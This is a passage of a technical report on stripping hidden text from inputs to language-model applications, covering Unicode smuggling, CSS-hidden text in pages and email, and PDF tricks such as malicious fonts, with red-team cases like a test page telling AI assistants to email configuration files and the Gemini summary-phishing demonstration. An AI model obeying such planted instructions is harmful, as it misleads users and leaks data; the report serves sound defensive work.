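Normalising before mapping keeps the table of look-alikes short, because normalisation already converts full-width and many ornamental letters to plain ones. The reverse order can also work. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (Mady, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper on detecting AI-written text, maps look-alikes first, but its table has to include the full-width and stylised letters.

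The last step guards against hidden characters that cleaning itself creates. AWS's *Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling* gives an example in Java, which stores every character above U+FFFF as two halves. An attacker can put one complete pair between the two halves of a tag character. A filter that runs once deletes the inner pair, which joins the outer halves into a new tag character. AWS's corrected function repeats until the text stops changing and deletes any unpaired half.

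The corrected function has a fault too. It looks for stray halves by testing only the last 16 bits of each code point, so it also deletes some complete characters, such as the rare Chinese character at U+2D800. A developer who borrows the function should test it on ordinary text in several languages as well as on attacks.

### Comparing the original with the cleaned text

A simple detector can compare the two versions and raise an alert when they differ. On ordinary documents it would raise far too many false alarms, because thorough normalisation also changes the non-breaking spaces and ellipsis characters that word processors insert automatically.

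It is more useful to check which characters cleaning removed and how many. A tag character outside a flag emoji has no ordinary explanation, and neither does a long run of zero-width characters. The binary code in Reverse CAPTCHA uses eight characters for every letter, so a 12-character instruction produces a run of 96. A single joiner between two Persian letters is normal spelling. The check can also include a count of the words that a filter for suspicious phrases matches only after cleaning. People who split or respell these words usually do so to evade the filter, though in email they may be spammers with no interest in language models.

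### What normalisation changes

Unicode often has more than one way to write the same character. The letter é can be a single code point or an e followed by a combining accent. The Unicode Consortium calls such sequences canonically equivalent, meaning they should always look and behave the same. Normalising text to NFC converts them to one standard version, usually the single code point. Much text is already in NFC, so this step seldom changes anything.

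The form called NFKC goes further. It also merges characters that are compatibility equivalent, meaning that they stand for the same abstract character but may look different. The results vary from useful to harmful:

| Text | Character concerned | After NFKC |
|---|---|---|
| Ａ | Full-width A, U+FF21 | A |
| ﬁ | Joined letters f and i, U+FB01 | fi |
| 10² | Superscript two, U+00B2 | 102 |
| 1¼ | One quarter, U+00BC | 11⁄4 |
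| (nothing visible) | Zero-width space, U+200B | No change |
| (nothing visible) | Tag character for H, U+E0048 | No change |
| о | Cyrillic o, U+043E | No change |

NFKC is no substitute for stripping or mapping. It leaves invisible characters unchanged because they aren't variants of other characters, and Cyrillic letters unchanged because they belong to a different alphabet.

NFKC can also put errors into a summary without any attacker. A count of 10² in a laboratory report would become 102, which looks plausible, and a dose of 1¼ tablets would read as eleven quarters. A support check would pass the wrong figure if its reference text had been converted the same way. The Unicode Consortium warns that NFKC "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text" and compares it with converting everything to capitals, which helps in a search but alters the text. The reading copy should therefore be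 normalised with NFC and the scanning copy with NFKC.

### Mapping look-alike letters

No Unicode normalisation form merges a Cyrillic о with a Latin o, so a program needs a table of look-alikes to convert them, and no table is complete. *Occluded Oculus* (2026), a paper on disguising an author's writing style, cites earlier researchers who found no tool that converted every look-alike to Latin and had to finish the conversion by hand.

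Applying a table of look-alike letters to all text would ruin genuine Russian or Greek, because it would replace some letters of each word and leave the rest. A narrower rule replaces letters only in words that mix alphabets. This rule would miss words written entirely in Cyrillic look-alikes, such as "соре", which looks just like the English word "cope". It would also change scientific terms that properly mix Greek and Latin letters, such as "β-carotene".

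Neither mistake matters much if only the scanning copy is mapped, because the worst result there is a missed phrase or a false alarm. The reading copy rarely needs mapping, since a model can often read a word with one foreign letter in it. Mapping also does nothing against the other disguises in *SoK*, which include Morse code, a change of language, and instructions split into harmless-looking fragments.

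### When normalisation helps a classifier

Many applications pass the scanning copy to a classifier, a small model trained to sort text into types. Mady and colleagues tested where normalisation belongs in that setup. Their classifier separates AI-written from human text, and the test collection includes disguised copies of each text, some with look-alike letters or zero-width spaces. They trained it on either raw or normalised text and then used it on either raw or normalised text. The figures are the shares of AI-written texts it detected when it wrongly flagged 1% of human ones:

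| | Used on raw text | Used on normalised text |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on raw text | 93.78% | 96.57% |
| Trained on normalised text | 79.48% | 94.52% |

Normalising text at the time of use helped whether or not the training data had been normalised. Normalising the training data hurt whether or not text was normalised at use, because it turned the disguised training texts into exact copies of the originals, which the researchers' preparation then removed as duplicates. This eliminated 35.4% of a sample of 1,892 texts and left the classifier with no examples of the disguises to train on.

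The effect is much larger for texts disguised with look-alike letters or zero-width spaces. After training on normalised text, the classifier detected only 11.05% of raw texts with look-alikes and 1.12% of those with zero-width spaces. Training on raw text raised these figures to 85.78% and 73.80%, and also normalising texts when the classifier was used raised both to 96.98%. The paper's abstract reports the full rise as the gain of its best configuration, but it took both changes to produce it. Detection of the other ten types of text in the collection barely improved.

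Each figure comes from a single training run, and three runs of one configuration differed by as much as 10.68 points. The two-point gap in the right-hand column could be chance, while the 14-point gap on the left is larger than that spread. The experiment used only English text and did not test prompt injection. Its explanation should still apply to a classifier that detects hidden instructions, because removing disguised examples from the training data would also leave that classifier without them to learn from. Until someone tests this, the sensible choice is to train on raw examples and normalise text only when the classifier is in use.

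The paper's cleaning steps also delete every accent, which turns "résumé" into "resume". That is acceptable for a classifier, but it is another reason not to give the scanning copy to the model that writes the summary.

### Which characters to keep

The simplest rule is to delete every character in the table of classes. This does little harm to plain English text beyond breaking a few emoji, but it damages spelling in other languages. Persian writers use U+200C, the zero-width non-joiner, to separate a prefix from its verb, as in *mi-khāham* ("I want"), and without it the letters run together. In Sinhala, the "Sri" of "Sri Lanka" needs U+200D, the zero-width joiner. Many emoji also depend on this character. The woman programmer emoji, for example, is a woman and a laptop joined by U+200D, and deleting the joiner leaves two separate pictures.

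Graves warns against deleting all zero-width characters for this reason and recommends targeting the patterns that encoding schemes use. A list of known patterns soon goes out of date, however. Li and colleagues, for example, built their marks from random sequences of 121 invisible characters, which follow neither of the two encodings in Reverse CAPTCHA. It is safer to describe the places where ordinary writing uses each character and delete it everywhere else:

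- Keep a joiner only when it stands alone between two letters of a script that uses it, or between two emoji.
- Keep tag characters only inside the complete sequences for the three flags. England's consists of a black flag, U+1F3F4, the tag characters for "gbeng" and the closing tag U+E007F.
- Keep a variation selector only when it stands alone after a character that Unicode lists as having variants.
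- Delete zero-width spaces and the other format characters.

An attacker who knows these rules could still hide a message by including or omitting permitted joiners, at one bit per joiner. The risk is small, because the message would need a long document in a suitable script, and the model would need a hint and a tool to read it. An application that handles only English can prevent this by deleting joiners outside emoji.

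If the flags don't matter, deleting all tag characters is even simpler. AWS accepts that a model will then receive the flags of England, Scotland and Wales as plain black flags, which matters little for a summary. Exempting the flags is more important when tag characters trigger an alert than when they are just deleted, because these flags caused the false matches in Microsoft's early search for tag characters in email.

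Direction controls need a different rule, because deleting them can leave text that differs from what readers see. The override character U+202E makes the text after it run from right to left, so a file that stores 1234 displays 4321, but the model receives 1234 if the filter deletes the override. The filter should flag the passage so that a later step can compare it with the displayed page. The direction marks U+200E and U+200F are common in Arabic and Hebrew documents, and a filter can usually delete them from the model's copy because the order of the stored letters stays the same.

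Li and colleagues propose that authors mark their work to provide evidence if a model is trained on it. Deleting the marks from a summariser's temporary copy does not harm these authors. But if a company saves the cleaned text and later trains a model on it, the marks can no longer provide that evidence.

### Deleting, escaping or rejecting

A filter that finds an unwanted character can delete it, replace it with a visible code such as "[U+200B]", or refuse the whole input. Deletion is best for the copy the model reads, because it gives the model roughly what a person sees, and a mistaken deletion usually just misspells a word or changes an emoji.

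Visible escaping preserves the evidence, so it is the right choice for logs and for people investigating alerts. It is less suitable for the model's input, because the 96 zero-width characters of a short hidden instruction would become 96 codes in the middle of a sentence. Escaping also leaves the hidden message recoverable. LinkedIn and Reddit put escape codes for many invisible characters into their page source, and Li and colleagues could still recover everything the characters encoded. An agent with a Python tool could do the same. The worst variant is to decode tag characters into ordinary letters for transparency and pass the result to the model, because this turns an instruction the model would probably have ignored into one it can easily read.

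Rejection works for short fields with a predictable format, such as a product code or an invoice number. Salesforce's *Validate User-Controlled Data Added to a Prompt* advises developers to define which characters, including zero-width ones, are acceptable, and to leave the data out of the prompt if it fails the test. Amazon's filtering service for language models can block text that contains tag characters, but AWS notes that the service cannot clean the text and pass it on, and advises checking for false alarms on real traffic first. Rejection is usually too strict for whole documents, because it would block Persian emails and marked manuscripts along with attacks, and anyone who could add one invisible character to a shared document could stop others from summarising it.

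### A sanitiser that inserts an invisible character

The enclawed framework shows how these choices can conflict within a single function. Metere designed it for companies that run AI assistants on sensitive data and does not present it as a complete defence against prompt injection. Before untrusted text enters a prompt, the function takes five steps:

1. It replaces ASCII control characters, except the tab, with a visible replacement symbol.
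2. It deletes the direction controls U+202A to U+202E and U+2066 to U+2069.
3. It deletes the zero-width characters U+200B to U+200D, U+2060 and U+FEFF.
4. It puts a visible marker before any line that begins with a role label such as "system:", so that the model treats the line as quoted text.
5. It inserts a zero-width character before any line of three backticks.

The last step protects code blocks in Markdown, a common format for simple documents. Three backticks open or close a code block, so if an application wraps untrusted text in one, a line of backticks inside the text could close it early. The zero-width character prevents this, but any later filter that deletes zero-width characters will make the backticks work again. A monitor that searches prompts for invisible characters will also flag the sanitiser's own output.

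Running the same function twice does no harm, because the fifth step restores what the third deletes. But a second tool that cleans the text can remove the invisible characters the fifth step added, and a system that filters at several points is likely to have such a tool. A visible character, such as a backslash or a space, would avoid this conflict, but the application's developers would need to confirm that it also stops the backticks from closing the block. In either case, steps that add protective marks should come after every step that deletes characters.

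The listed ranges also omit tag characters and variation selectors, so an instruction written in tag characters would pass through all five steps unchanged. The second step removes direction overrides without flagging the passage, and the third deletes the joiners that Persian, Sinhala and emoji need. Taken literally, the first step would also replace line breaks, which are control characters, so the fourth and fifth steps would have only one line to examine.

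Metere reports that all 356 of the framework's tests pass, including 95 that simulate attacks. Two further tests would be worth adding to any sanitiser. The first sends a character from every class through the whole pipeline, along with a paragraph of Persian and a few flag emoji. The second runs another filter over the result and checks that the protective marks remain.

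## Removing hidden text from web pages and email

Most text hidden in web pages and emails uses ordinary letters, so a character filter doesn't remove it. A style rule or the text's position in the code hides it, so a sanitiser has to work out whether a person would see it.

HTML, the markup language of web pages and most email, stores text in text nodes, attributes and comments. Text nodes are the words between tags, such as a heading or a paragraph. Attributes are written inside a tag. They include alt text, which describes an image, and ARIA labels, which describe buttons and menus to screen readers (programs that read pages aloud to blind people). Comments are notes for programmers. A second language, CSS, sets the colour, size and position of each element, and its `display:none` setting removes an element from the displayed page.

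### Six instructions on a page about bins

*Hidden prompts in web content* (Saxton, 2026) describes a test with a fake council page about bin collections. People who opened it saw the collection days and a price of £52 a year. The page also contained six instructions for AI assistants, including one to email configuration files to an outside address and one to tell the user that the subscription was free.

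Saxton put one instruction in each of six places: an HTML comment, the alt text of an image, a block set to `display:none`, white text on a white background, a one-pixel element that screen readers skip, and a visible note addressed to AI assistants. Ordinary extraction dropped the comment and the alt text because neither is a text node. It kept the other four as normal page text because this kind of extractor never applies the CSS. Three of those four were hidden from people, and the fourth was the visible note, which a tool for removing hidden text isn't meant to delete.

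Saxton then asked about the bins through three routes into a home-built system of AI agents. Each time, the models gave the right prices and days, listed the four instructions as untrusted text and followed none of them. The models could recognise the instructions because they were worded as commands. A hidden sentence stating that the subscription was free would have looked like ordinary information about the bins.

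Saxton does not rely on the models' judgement either, writing that "a refusal the model chooses is a behaviour, not a control". In that system, once an agent has read a web page, a program outside the model blocks every tool call that would write, send or run anything. This limits the damage an agent can do but cannot correct a wrong price in a summary.

### Four ways to get text from HTML

An application can collect the text nodes, delete hidden elements by searching the source code, ask a browser for the final style of each element, or work from an image of the displayed page. The carriers that survive differ:

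| Carrier | Text nodes only | Rules applied to the source | Computed styles | Image of the page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comments | Removed | Removed | Removed | Removed |
| Page description | Removed | Depends on the rule | Removed | Removed |
| Alt and ARIA text | Removed | Depends on the rule | Removed | Removed |
| `display:none` | Survives | Partly removed | Removed | Removed |
| Zero opacity | Survives | Partly removed | Removed | Removed |
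| Tiny text | Survives | Partly removed | Removed below a set size | Mostly removed |
| Text matching its background | Survives | Unreliable | Removed below a set contrast | Faint text can survive |
| Off-screen text | Survives | Partly removed | Removed | Removed |
| Text covered by another element | Survives | Survives | Removed with a separate test | Removed |

The column for computed styles assumes that a program tests every one of these properties, which the browser's built-in functions do not do.

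The browser property `textContent` is a typical text-node extractor. According to MDN's *Node*, it returns the text of every element, hidden or not, and leaves out comments. It also returns the contents of script elements, where many sites put structured data for search engines, so an instruction there stays in the extracted text unless the extractor removes scripts first.

Applications often add back the text this method removes. PixieBrix's *Rules reference*, the documentation for a browser extension that cleans pages for AI agents, notes that agents frequently read a page's title and description first when summarising it. In Verma and Yadav's experiment, the description tag was also the hiding place that worked most often on Llama 4 Scout. An application that passes the raw source to the model includes the comments too. *When Skills Lie* (2026) describes this problem with Skills, files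 of recommended procedures that some AI agents load. The model receives all the comments in the file, but they are invisible to a user who reviews the formatted version.

A sanitiser can apply rules to the HTML source, deleting elements that use known hiding methods. This is fast and needs no browser, but it finds only styles that the sanitiser can read and match. Cisco Talos' *Too salty to handle*, a study of hidden text in email, gives two examples of text that this approach can miss. One phishing email set the font size to zero in a single rule at the top of the message, which applied to elements throughout it. A sanitiser that reads only each element's own style would have found nothing. Another email used a font size of one pixel, which a search for zero does not match.

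Web pages are harder because many load their styles from separate files. Common Crawl's *Measuring Web Accessibility from Crawl Archives* (2026) looked for text and background colours in the HTML of 428 popular home pages and found no colour pairs on 188 of them. When the HTML gave only the text colour, the audit treated the background as white, so white text on a dark banner could be recorded as white on white. A sanitiser that did the same would delete that text, even though readers can see it.

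**Computed styles.** A headless browser, which runs without a window under a program's control, loads the page with its stylesheets and scripts, and the program can then read the final style of each element. The easiest method is to read the `innerText` property, which MDN's *HTMLElement* describes as roughly the text a person would get by selecting and copying. It leaves out elements set to `display:none` but keeps white text, which can be copied like any other, as well as transparent, tiny and off-screen text. On Saxton's page, it would remove one more instruction than ordinary extraction and leave three.

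`innerText` would do worse on real injections. Khodayari and colleagues found 2,703 injections hidden by styling, but only 281 of them used the display or visibility settings, so `innerText` would have removed about one in ten.

This behaviour may also explain part of Verma and Yadav's results, where instructions in transparent blocks sometimes changed summaries but instructions in undisplayed blocks never did. The models received both the HTML and the displayed text. If the researchers' script extracted the displayed text with `innerText`, the transparent instructions would have appeared in both, with nothing in the extracted text to mark them as hidden. The undisplayed instructions would have appeared only in the HTML.

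`innerText` can also return hidden text. If the element itself is not rendered, for example because a program parsed the HTML without attaching it to a page, `innerText` returns the same text as `textContent`. The program then passes on all the hidden text without any error message.

Another built-in function, `checkVisibility()`, tests whether the browser gives an element a box on the page. According to pub.dev's *checkVisibility method*, a developer can add checks for zero opacity and for the visibility setting. None of these checks detects text hidden by its colour, size or position, or by an overlapping element. The function also returns "false" for an element set to `display:contents`, which has no box even though its text still appears. Deleting every element that fails the check would therefore remove some visible text.

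A thorough sanitiser needs its own tests for hidden text. Khodayari and colleagues measured each element's size, font, contrast, opacity, clipping and position. They also checked which element was on top at the text's location, to find text covered by something else. A cookie banner can also cover legitimate text, so a sanitiser should close banners and pop-ups before it runs this test. It should count text further down the page as visible, since a reader can scroll to it. The researchers gave each page 30 seconds for its scripts to finish, which is acceptable in a study but slow for a person waiting for a summary.

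**Working from an image of the page** removes almost everything that the browser does not display. It also handles malicious fonts, which draw one character on the screen while the file stores another. No style test can find this trick, which is described in work cited by *CrackedPDFs*. However, processing images costs much more, and a model can read fainter text than a person can. *Clouding the Mirror* (2026), a paper on attacks against phishing detectors, warns that models can pick up barely visible text from a rendered page. Willison describes a demonstration by the browser company Brave in which a screenshot contained instructions aimed at Perplexity's AI browser, Comet, that were too faint for people to notice.

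With a full set of style tests, or with an image, only the visible note on Saxton's page would reach the model.

### What a visibility threshold costs

Colour, size and position vary continuously, so a sanitiser needs a limit beyond which it treats text as hidden. For colour, the usual measure is the contrast ratio from the web accessibility guidelines:

*contrast = (L₁ + 0.05) / (L₂ + 0.05)*

Here *L₁* is the relative luminance (roughly, the brightness) of the lighter colour and *L₂* is that of the darker one. Relative luminance runs from 0 for black to 1 for white. Black on white has a ratio of 21, and white on white has a ratio of 1. The guidelines require at least 4.5 for normal-size text. A medium grey such as #999999 reaches only about 2.8 on white, yet most people can read it, and many websites use similar greys for dates and captions.

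A limit of 4.5 suited Khodayari and colleagues' count because they applied it only to passages already confirmed as injections, so a mistake only affected a statistic. A sanitiser applies its limit to all the text on every page, where a mistake deletes legitimate text.

It would make many such mistakes. WebAIM (2025), an annual survey of a million home pages, found text below the guidelines' contrast limits on 79.1% of them, with an average of 29.6 instances per page. The share rose to 83.9% in 2026, according to Agiledrop's *Web accessibility just got worse, a year into EAA enforcement*. In Common Crawl's audit, about four in ten colour pairs fell below 4.5. Lowering the limit to 3, which the guidelines allow for large text, helped only a little, and the median site still failed about a quarter of its pairs. Much of this pale text is in navigation links, form labels and footers. A summary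 can omit navigation links, but it may need the footer if that contains the conditions of an offer.

The limit for deletion should therefore be much closer to 1. Very pale grey text (#EEEEEE on white) has a contrast ratio of about 1.2, and few people would notice it. No published test establishes the best value, so a developer has to try different limits on ordinary pages and check what each one deletes. An attacker who knows the limit can choose a colour with a contrast ratio just above it. One answer is to use two limits, deleting text below the lower one and flagging text between them for a closer look.

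PixieBrix removes text with a font size of zero, and Khodayari and colleagues counted anything up to one pixel as hidden, so both miss two-pixel text, which nobody can read. Raising the limit to a few pixels should remove little readable text. Some designers set a container's font size to zero to close the gaps between the items inside it, then give each item a normal size. The sanitiser should therefore test the element that directly holds the words, not its container.

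A headless browser has to scroll through the page before it tests the opacity of text. Some sites fade paragraphs in as the reader scrolls, and those paragraphs are fully transparent when the page first loads. Testing them at that point would mark text that readers see as hidden.

### Text hidden for good reasons

Websites often hide text meant for screen readers by shrinking it to one pixel or moving it off the screen. PixieBrix's extension keeps this text, which it recognises by common class names such as `sr-only` and by the usual combination of size and position. One reason is that Amazon's search results store prices this way, and an agent could not compare products without them. Attackers can exploit this exception, because anyone can put `sr-only` on an element. PixieBrix's other rules would then have to recognise a malicious instruction by its wording.

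The one-pixel instruction on Saxton's page shows how to narrow the exception. The element was also marked as hidden from screen readers, so no person could have read it by sight or by ear, and a sanitiser can safely delete such text. The marker alone is not enough reason to delete an element, because designers commonly put it on decorative icons that people can see. The average home page in WebAIM's survey used it 18 times.

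Web pages often use `display:none` to hide menus, tabs and FAQ answers until someone clicks to open them. PixieBrix's extension, which cleans a live page for an agent that uses the browser, leaves these elements in the page so that they keep working. An agent that reads only displayed text won't receive them, but an application that extracted the text nodes from the same cleaned page would still receive the undisplayed instruction from Saxton's test. A developer who borrows a tool's cleaning rules therefore has to check how that tool reads the page afterwards.

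If a reader can open a collapsed panel with a button on the page, a sanitiser preparing the page for a summary can open the panel and keep its text. It can remove undisplayed text that nothing on the page reveals.

Alt text and ARIA labels are hidden from sighted readers, but for a blind user the description of a chart is part of the page. WebAIM counted an average of 58.6 images and 25 ARIA labels or descriptions per home page, so deleting all of this text would remove a lot of content. PixieBrix deletes one of these attributes only when its wording matches a known injection. It also blanks suspicious passages in structured data but leaves prices, ratings and availability unchanged. A false price would therefore pass, since it contains no suspicious wording. An application that only needs to summarize the visible page can avoid this problem by leaving structured data out.

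### What is different about email

Emails, unlike web pages, often contain preview text, which the inbox shows after the subject line. It is part of the message body, but styling hides it when the reader opens the email so that it doesn't appear twice. Cisco Talos found a phishing email impersonating the health insurer Blue Cross Blue Shield whose hidden preview text advertised soup recipes. A summariser can treat the preview as a separate field, like the subject, and keep it out of the body text.

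Many emails also contain separate layouts for phones and computers, and display whichever fits the screen. An extractor that ignores CSS collects both, so the model receives the same content twice, or two conflicting versions of it. The sanitiser should pick one screen size and keep only what appears at that size.

Cisco Talos searched a month of email from summer 2025 for nine common settings that hide content and found them far more often in spam than in legitimate messages. The sample consisted of messages that customers had reclassified, so it over-represents emails that a filter had misclassified. The count also includes invisible tracking images, which contain no text. Styling that hides content therefore justifies a closer look at a message, but legitimate senders use it too often for a filter to reject every email that contains it.

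Hidden text in email can mislead a model without giving it any instruction. When Cisco Talos researchers gave GPT-4o mini the full HTML of a phishing email that asked the recipient to keep a password, the model labelled it "Request Action". After they added a little hidden text, the model labelled it "Schedule Meeting". The researchers recommend stripping or escaping invisible text as soon as a message arrives, before any other tool reads it. They also found hidden text in HTML attachments, so those need the same cleaning.

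Unlike reading an email's source, rendering it in a headless browser can alert the sender that someone has opened it, because the browser may load remote images. Blocking the images prevents this, but browsers then tend to show the alt text instead, which can contain hidden text that rendering was meant to remove. The sanitiser can delete the alt attributes before rendering, or replace each image with an empty box of the same size.

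Any rule for deleting hidden text can also remove something the user wanted. *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (2026), a benchmark of hidden instructions on social websites, notes that sanitising pages may lower recall, so that a search over the cleaned pages finds less of the relevant material.

### Why plain text is not clean text

Developers often convert a page to plain text before giving it to a model, because plain text is short and looks harmless. Khodayari and colleagues' summarising test measured what this does to hidden instructions, because their 13 models received the same 100 pages in four formats:

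- **Plain text**, with the HTML tags removed by a common Python library.
- **HTML**, with its tags, attributes, scripts and comments.
- **Raw response**, which adds the server's headers to the HTML.
- **Snapshot**, a structured text description that a browser tool generates from the rendered page.

Each format had 1,300 trials:

| Format | Followed the injection | Failed to give a usable answer |
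|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Snapshot | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| Raw response | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Plain text was the most dangerous format even though it contains the fewest carriers. According to the researchers, HTML shows the model where an instruction sits, such as inside a comment or an undisplayed block, and the model can take this as a sign that the text isn't part of the article. Converting to plain text removes these signs, so the instruction reads like any other sentence.

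Part of the apparent safety of HTML and raw responses comes from models failing to produce a summary (last column of the table), since a model that produces no summary cannot follow a hidden instruction. These formats are long, and they exceeded the amount of text that some models can take in. The small models, which followed hidden instructions most often in plain text, also had the most trouble with long input.

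Failed trials do not explain the whole gap between plain text and HTML. About 264 of the HTML trials failed. If the models had followed the injection in 8% of those trials, the rate of the small models on plain text, the HTML rate would still rise only to 2.7%. Results from the two closed commercial models also suggest that failures are not the full explanation. These models seldom failed, and the paper's rates imply that all five successful injections against them were in plain text.

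Neither fact proves that the signs of hiding protect the model. An injection is also a smaller share of the input in a long HTML file, which may weaken it even when the whole file fits in the context window. Snapshots are shorter, but a description of the rendered page can leave out some of the hidden text, so the model never receives it. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to test models on the same HTML with and without the hiding styles.

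Giving the model raw HTML is not a good defence. Besides the cost and the failures, models and browsers read broken markup differently. *Clouding the Mirror* describes pages with a malformed or commented-out closing tag, which a browser handles by strict rules. A model may treat the tag as the end of the document and the hidden text after it as new, higher-priority instructions.

Converting a page to plain text removes comments and attributes but keeps the words that CSS was hiding, so it does not sanitise the page. An application should decide what is visible while it still has the styles, delete the rest, and then convert the page to text.

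### What the large providers say they remove

Paubox's *Flaw in Google Gemini allows email summaries to be used for phishing* describes a public demonstration in July 2025 in which a researcher named Figueroa hid an instruction in an email with white text and a font size of zero. When the recipient asked Google's Gemini model to summarise the email in Gmail, Gemini added a false warning that the recipient's password had been compromised, with a fake support number. Figueroa recommended neutralising hidden text before Gemini reads it and searching finished summaries for urgent messages, links and phone numbers.

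Google replied that it trains its models to resist such attacks (quoted in IT Brew's *In summary researcher demos prompt injection attack on Gemini*, 2025). A month before the demonstration, Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) had listed the company's other defences. Classifiers discard content that contains malicious instructions, reminders in the prompt keep the model on its task, and users have to confirm risky actions. Another defence, "markdown sanitization", stops Gemini from displaying external images but does not clean the incoming email. *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) adds quick pattern-based blocks and regular retraining of the classifiers. Neither article mentions removing text because CSS hides it.

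Microsoft (2025) names white text on a white background as a way to hide instructions. Yet Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections* (2026) explains that Microsoft's search system indexes hidden text in emails and attachments, making it available to the Copilot assistant. The security company Permiso found that text hidden with HTML and CSS could still influence Copilot's email summaries. The results differed between Outlook's summary button, its chat pane and Teams, according to TechRepublic's *Researchers Uncover New Phishing Risk Hidden Inside Microsoft Copilot*.

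In a July notice, Microsoft (2026) announced that its email security product would detect prompt injections and quarantine the messages flagged with the highest confidence. The feature comes with the more expensive subscriptions. Administrators can also stop Copilot from using external email in its answers, which excludes the hidden text along with the rest of those messages.

Brave's *Agentic Browser Security* reported that Perplexity's Comet browser originally passed part of a web page straight to its model when a user asked for a summary. Perplexity later released BrowseSafe, a detection model that scans a page's full HTML, including hidden elements and comments, according to C# Corner's *Perplexity Launches BrowseSafe to Secure the Next Era of Agentic Web Browsing*. The Decoder's *Perplexity's BrowseSafe tries to patch the gaping security holes* reports that in Perplexity's tests, attacks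 in comments were easier to detect than those in visible places such as footers. If hiding an attack makes it easier to detect, a detector should scan the original page before a sanitiser deletes the hidden parts.

Google, Microsoft and Perplexity describe detecting and blocking attacks, but none states that it strips text hidden by CSS. They may strip it without saying so. A customer can test this by sending an email that conceals a different harmless fact with each hiding method and asking for a summary. Permiso's results suggest that it is worth repeating the test with every button and chat window that offers summaries.

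## Finding hidden text in PDFs by comparing the file with the page as displayed

A sanitiser for web pages can get the final style of each element from a browser. PDFs have no equivalent, because a PDF page is a list of drawing commands, such as choosing a font, setting a colour, moving to a point and drawing some characters, that a viewer carries out in order. To find out whether a person can see a sentence, a program must either work out the effect of every command or draw the page and read the text from the image using optical character recognition (OCR).

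### How a PDF hides ordinary text

Liu and Ming tested ten programs that both display PDFs and extract text from them, including Adobe Acrobat. The last column counts the programs that extracted text their own display did not show:

| Hiding method | How it works | Programs that extracted the text |
|---|---|---|
| White lettering | The text has the same colour as the page | 9 of 10 |
| Tiny lettering | The font size is close to zero | 10 of 10 |
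| Transparency | The text has zero opacity | 10 of 10 |
| Invisible render mode | A setting places characters without painting them | 9 of 10 |
| Covered text | A later command draws a solid shape over the text | 9 of 10 |
| Clipping | A mask limits drawing to an area without the text | 8 of 10 |
| Switched-off layer | The text belongs to a layer set not to display | 6 of 10 |
| Text outside the page | The coordinates lie beyond the page's edge | 3 of 10 |

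Some methods of hiding text also have ordinary uses. Scanning software often lays invisible text over the picture of a page so that people can search and copy it. A rule that deleted all text in the invisible render mode would leave no text to extract from such a document. Designers use layers for alternative versions of a drawing. Cropping a page usually moves its boundary without deleting the text beyond it.

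A page also has two boundaries. The CropBox marks the part that a viewer displays, and the MediaBox marks the whole sheet. Murray found that pdftotext, a common extractor, ignores text outside the MediaBox and text in switched-off layers, but that ChatGPT could read both in August 2025. A check built on pdftotext would therefore have missed text that ChatGPT could read.

Filters that target particular hiding methods miss some hidden text. In Liu and Ming's tests, OpenDataLoader, an extractor with built-in protection against hidden text, removed tiny text and switched-off layers but kept white, transparent, covered and clipped text. The Kimi K2.6 service dropped many hidden paragraphs but usually kept a few hidden characters at the end of a visible line. For example, it could extract LARK-27XQ9 from a page that displayed the review code LARK-27.

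### Fonts that display one text and store another

*Invisible Prompts, Visible Threats* (Xiong, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that needs none of these settings. A font file contains shapes, called glyphs, and a table that links each character code to a glyph. The code for "a" normally links to the shape of an a, but the format doesn't require this. A malicious font can link the character codes of an instruction to blank glyphs or to the shapes of other letters.

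*LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) used such a font to make an instruction for AI reviewers look like a copyright notice. The notice was visible on the page, so a search for white, tiny or covered text would have missed it. In Xiong and colleagues' tests on models from 2024 and 2025, hidden text promoting a company slogan succeeded in 70% of trials with PDFs and 47% with web pages. Hidden text promoting a political view succeeded in 63% of trials with PDFs and 20% with web pages.

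An attacker can also leave the glyphs alone and put false letters in the separate table that parsers use to extract text. Seven of the ten programs Liu and Ming tested used the false table, as did all six of the text-extraction tools they tested separately. ActualText, an accessibility feature, attaches replacement text to part of a page, so the page can display "SAFE" while an extractor returns "FRAUD". Five of the ten programs used the replacement text, but none of the six extraction tools did, so a file can mislead one application but not another.

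A filter that deletes hidden text can't repair these files, because the misleading words occupy the same place as the visible ones. Comparing the extracted words with an image of the page can still reveal the misleading ones.

### How PhantomLint makes the comparison

Murray's PhantomLint looks for hidden instructions in five steps:

1. **Extract** the text in blocks, each with its position on the page.
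2. **Search** each block for passages that resemble an instruction to a language model.
3. **Render** the smallest region of the page that contains a suspicious block.
4. **Read** that region with Tesseract, an open-source OCR program.
5. **Report** any suspicious words that are in the file but missing from the OCR text.

Suppose a CV contains the sentence "this candidate is well qualified" in white. The search flags the sentence, but that region of the rendered page is blank, so PhantomLint reports every word of the sentence. If the sentence is in black, OCR finds the same words and PhantomLint reports nothing.

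Before extraction, the tool widens the page boundaries and switches on every layer, because its parser would otherwise skip text outside the boundaries or on layers that are switched off. A developer who copies this step has to render the page image from the original file. An image rendered from the altered file would also show the hidden text, so the comparison would miss it.

The search uses a list of ten phrases, including "ignore all previous instructions" and "give a positive review". A small language model compares the meaning of each passage with the list, so a passage can match without using the same words. Murray also tried LLM-Guard, a ready-made library for detecting prompts, and found it less accurate.

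PhantomLint renders a small region because it compares lists of words and ignores their positions. If it compared whole pages, it could miss a hidden instruction whose words also appear in visible text elsewhere on the page. An attacker could still try to evade it by hiding an instruction within a visible paragraph that contains all the same words.

The comparison also misses changes in word order, because every extracted word is still on the page. For example, a parser may read down columns that a person reads across. If the columns contained products and prices, the model might attach a price to the wrong product.

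PhantomLint's published pseudocode returns its result after checking the first suspicious block. Implemented literally, it would stop at a harmless visible quotation on page 1 and never reach an injection on page 2, so a similar tool should check every block before it returns. The tool must also examine the same extracted text that the model will receive. PhantomLint extracts text from PDFs with PyMuPDF, and an application that uses a different parser may give its model text that PhantomLint never checked.

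### What Murray's results establish

Murray first made 26 synthetic files, 16 PDFs and 10 web pages, that covered the known hiding methods. PhantomLint found the hidden instruction in all of them. The font test was easy because the malicious font displayed every character as a blank. A font that displays the instruction as a copyright notice should also be caught, since OCR would read the notice instead of the instruction, but Murray did not test this.

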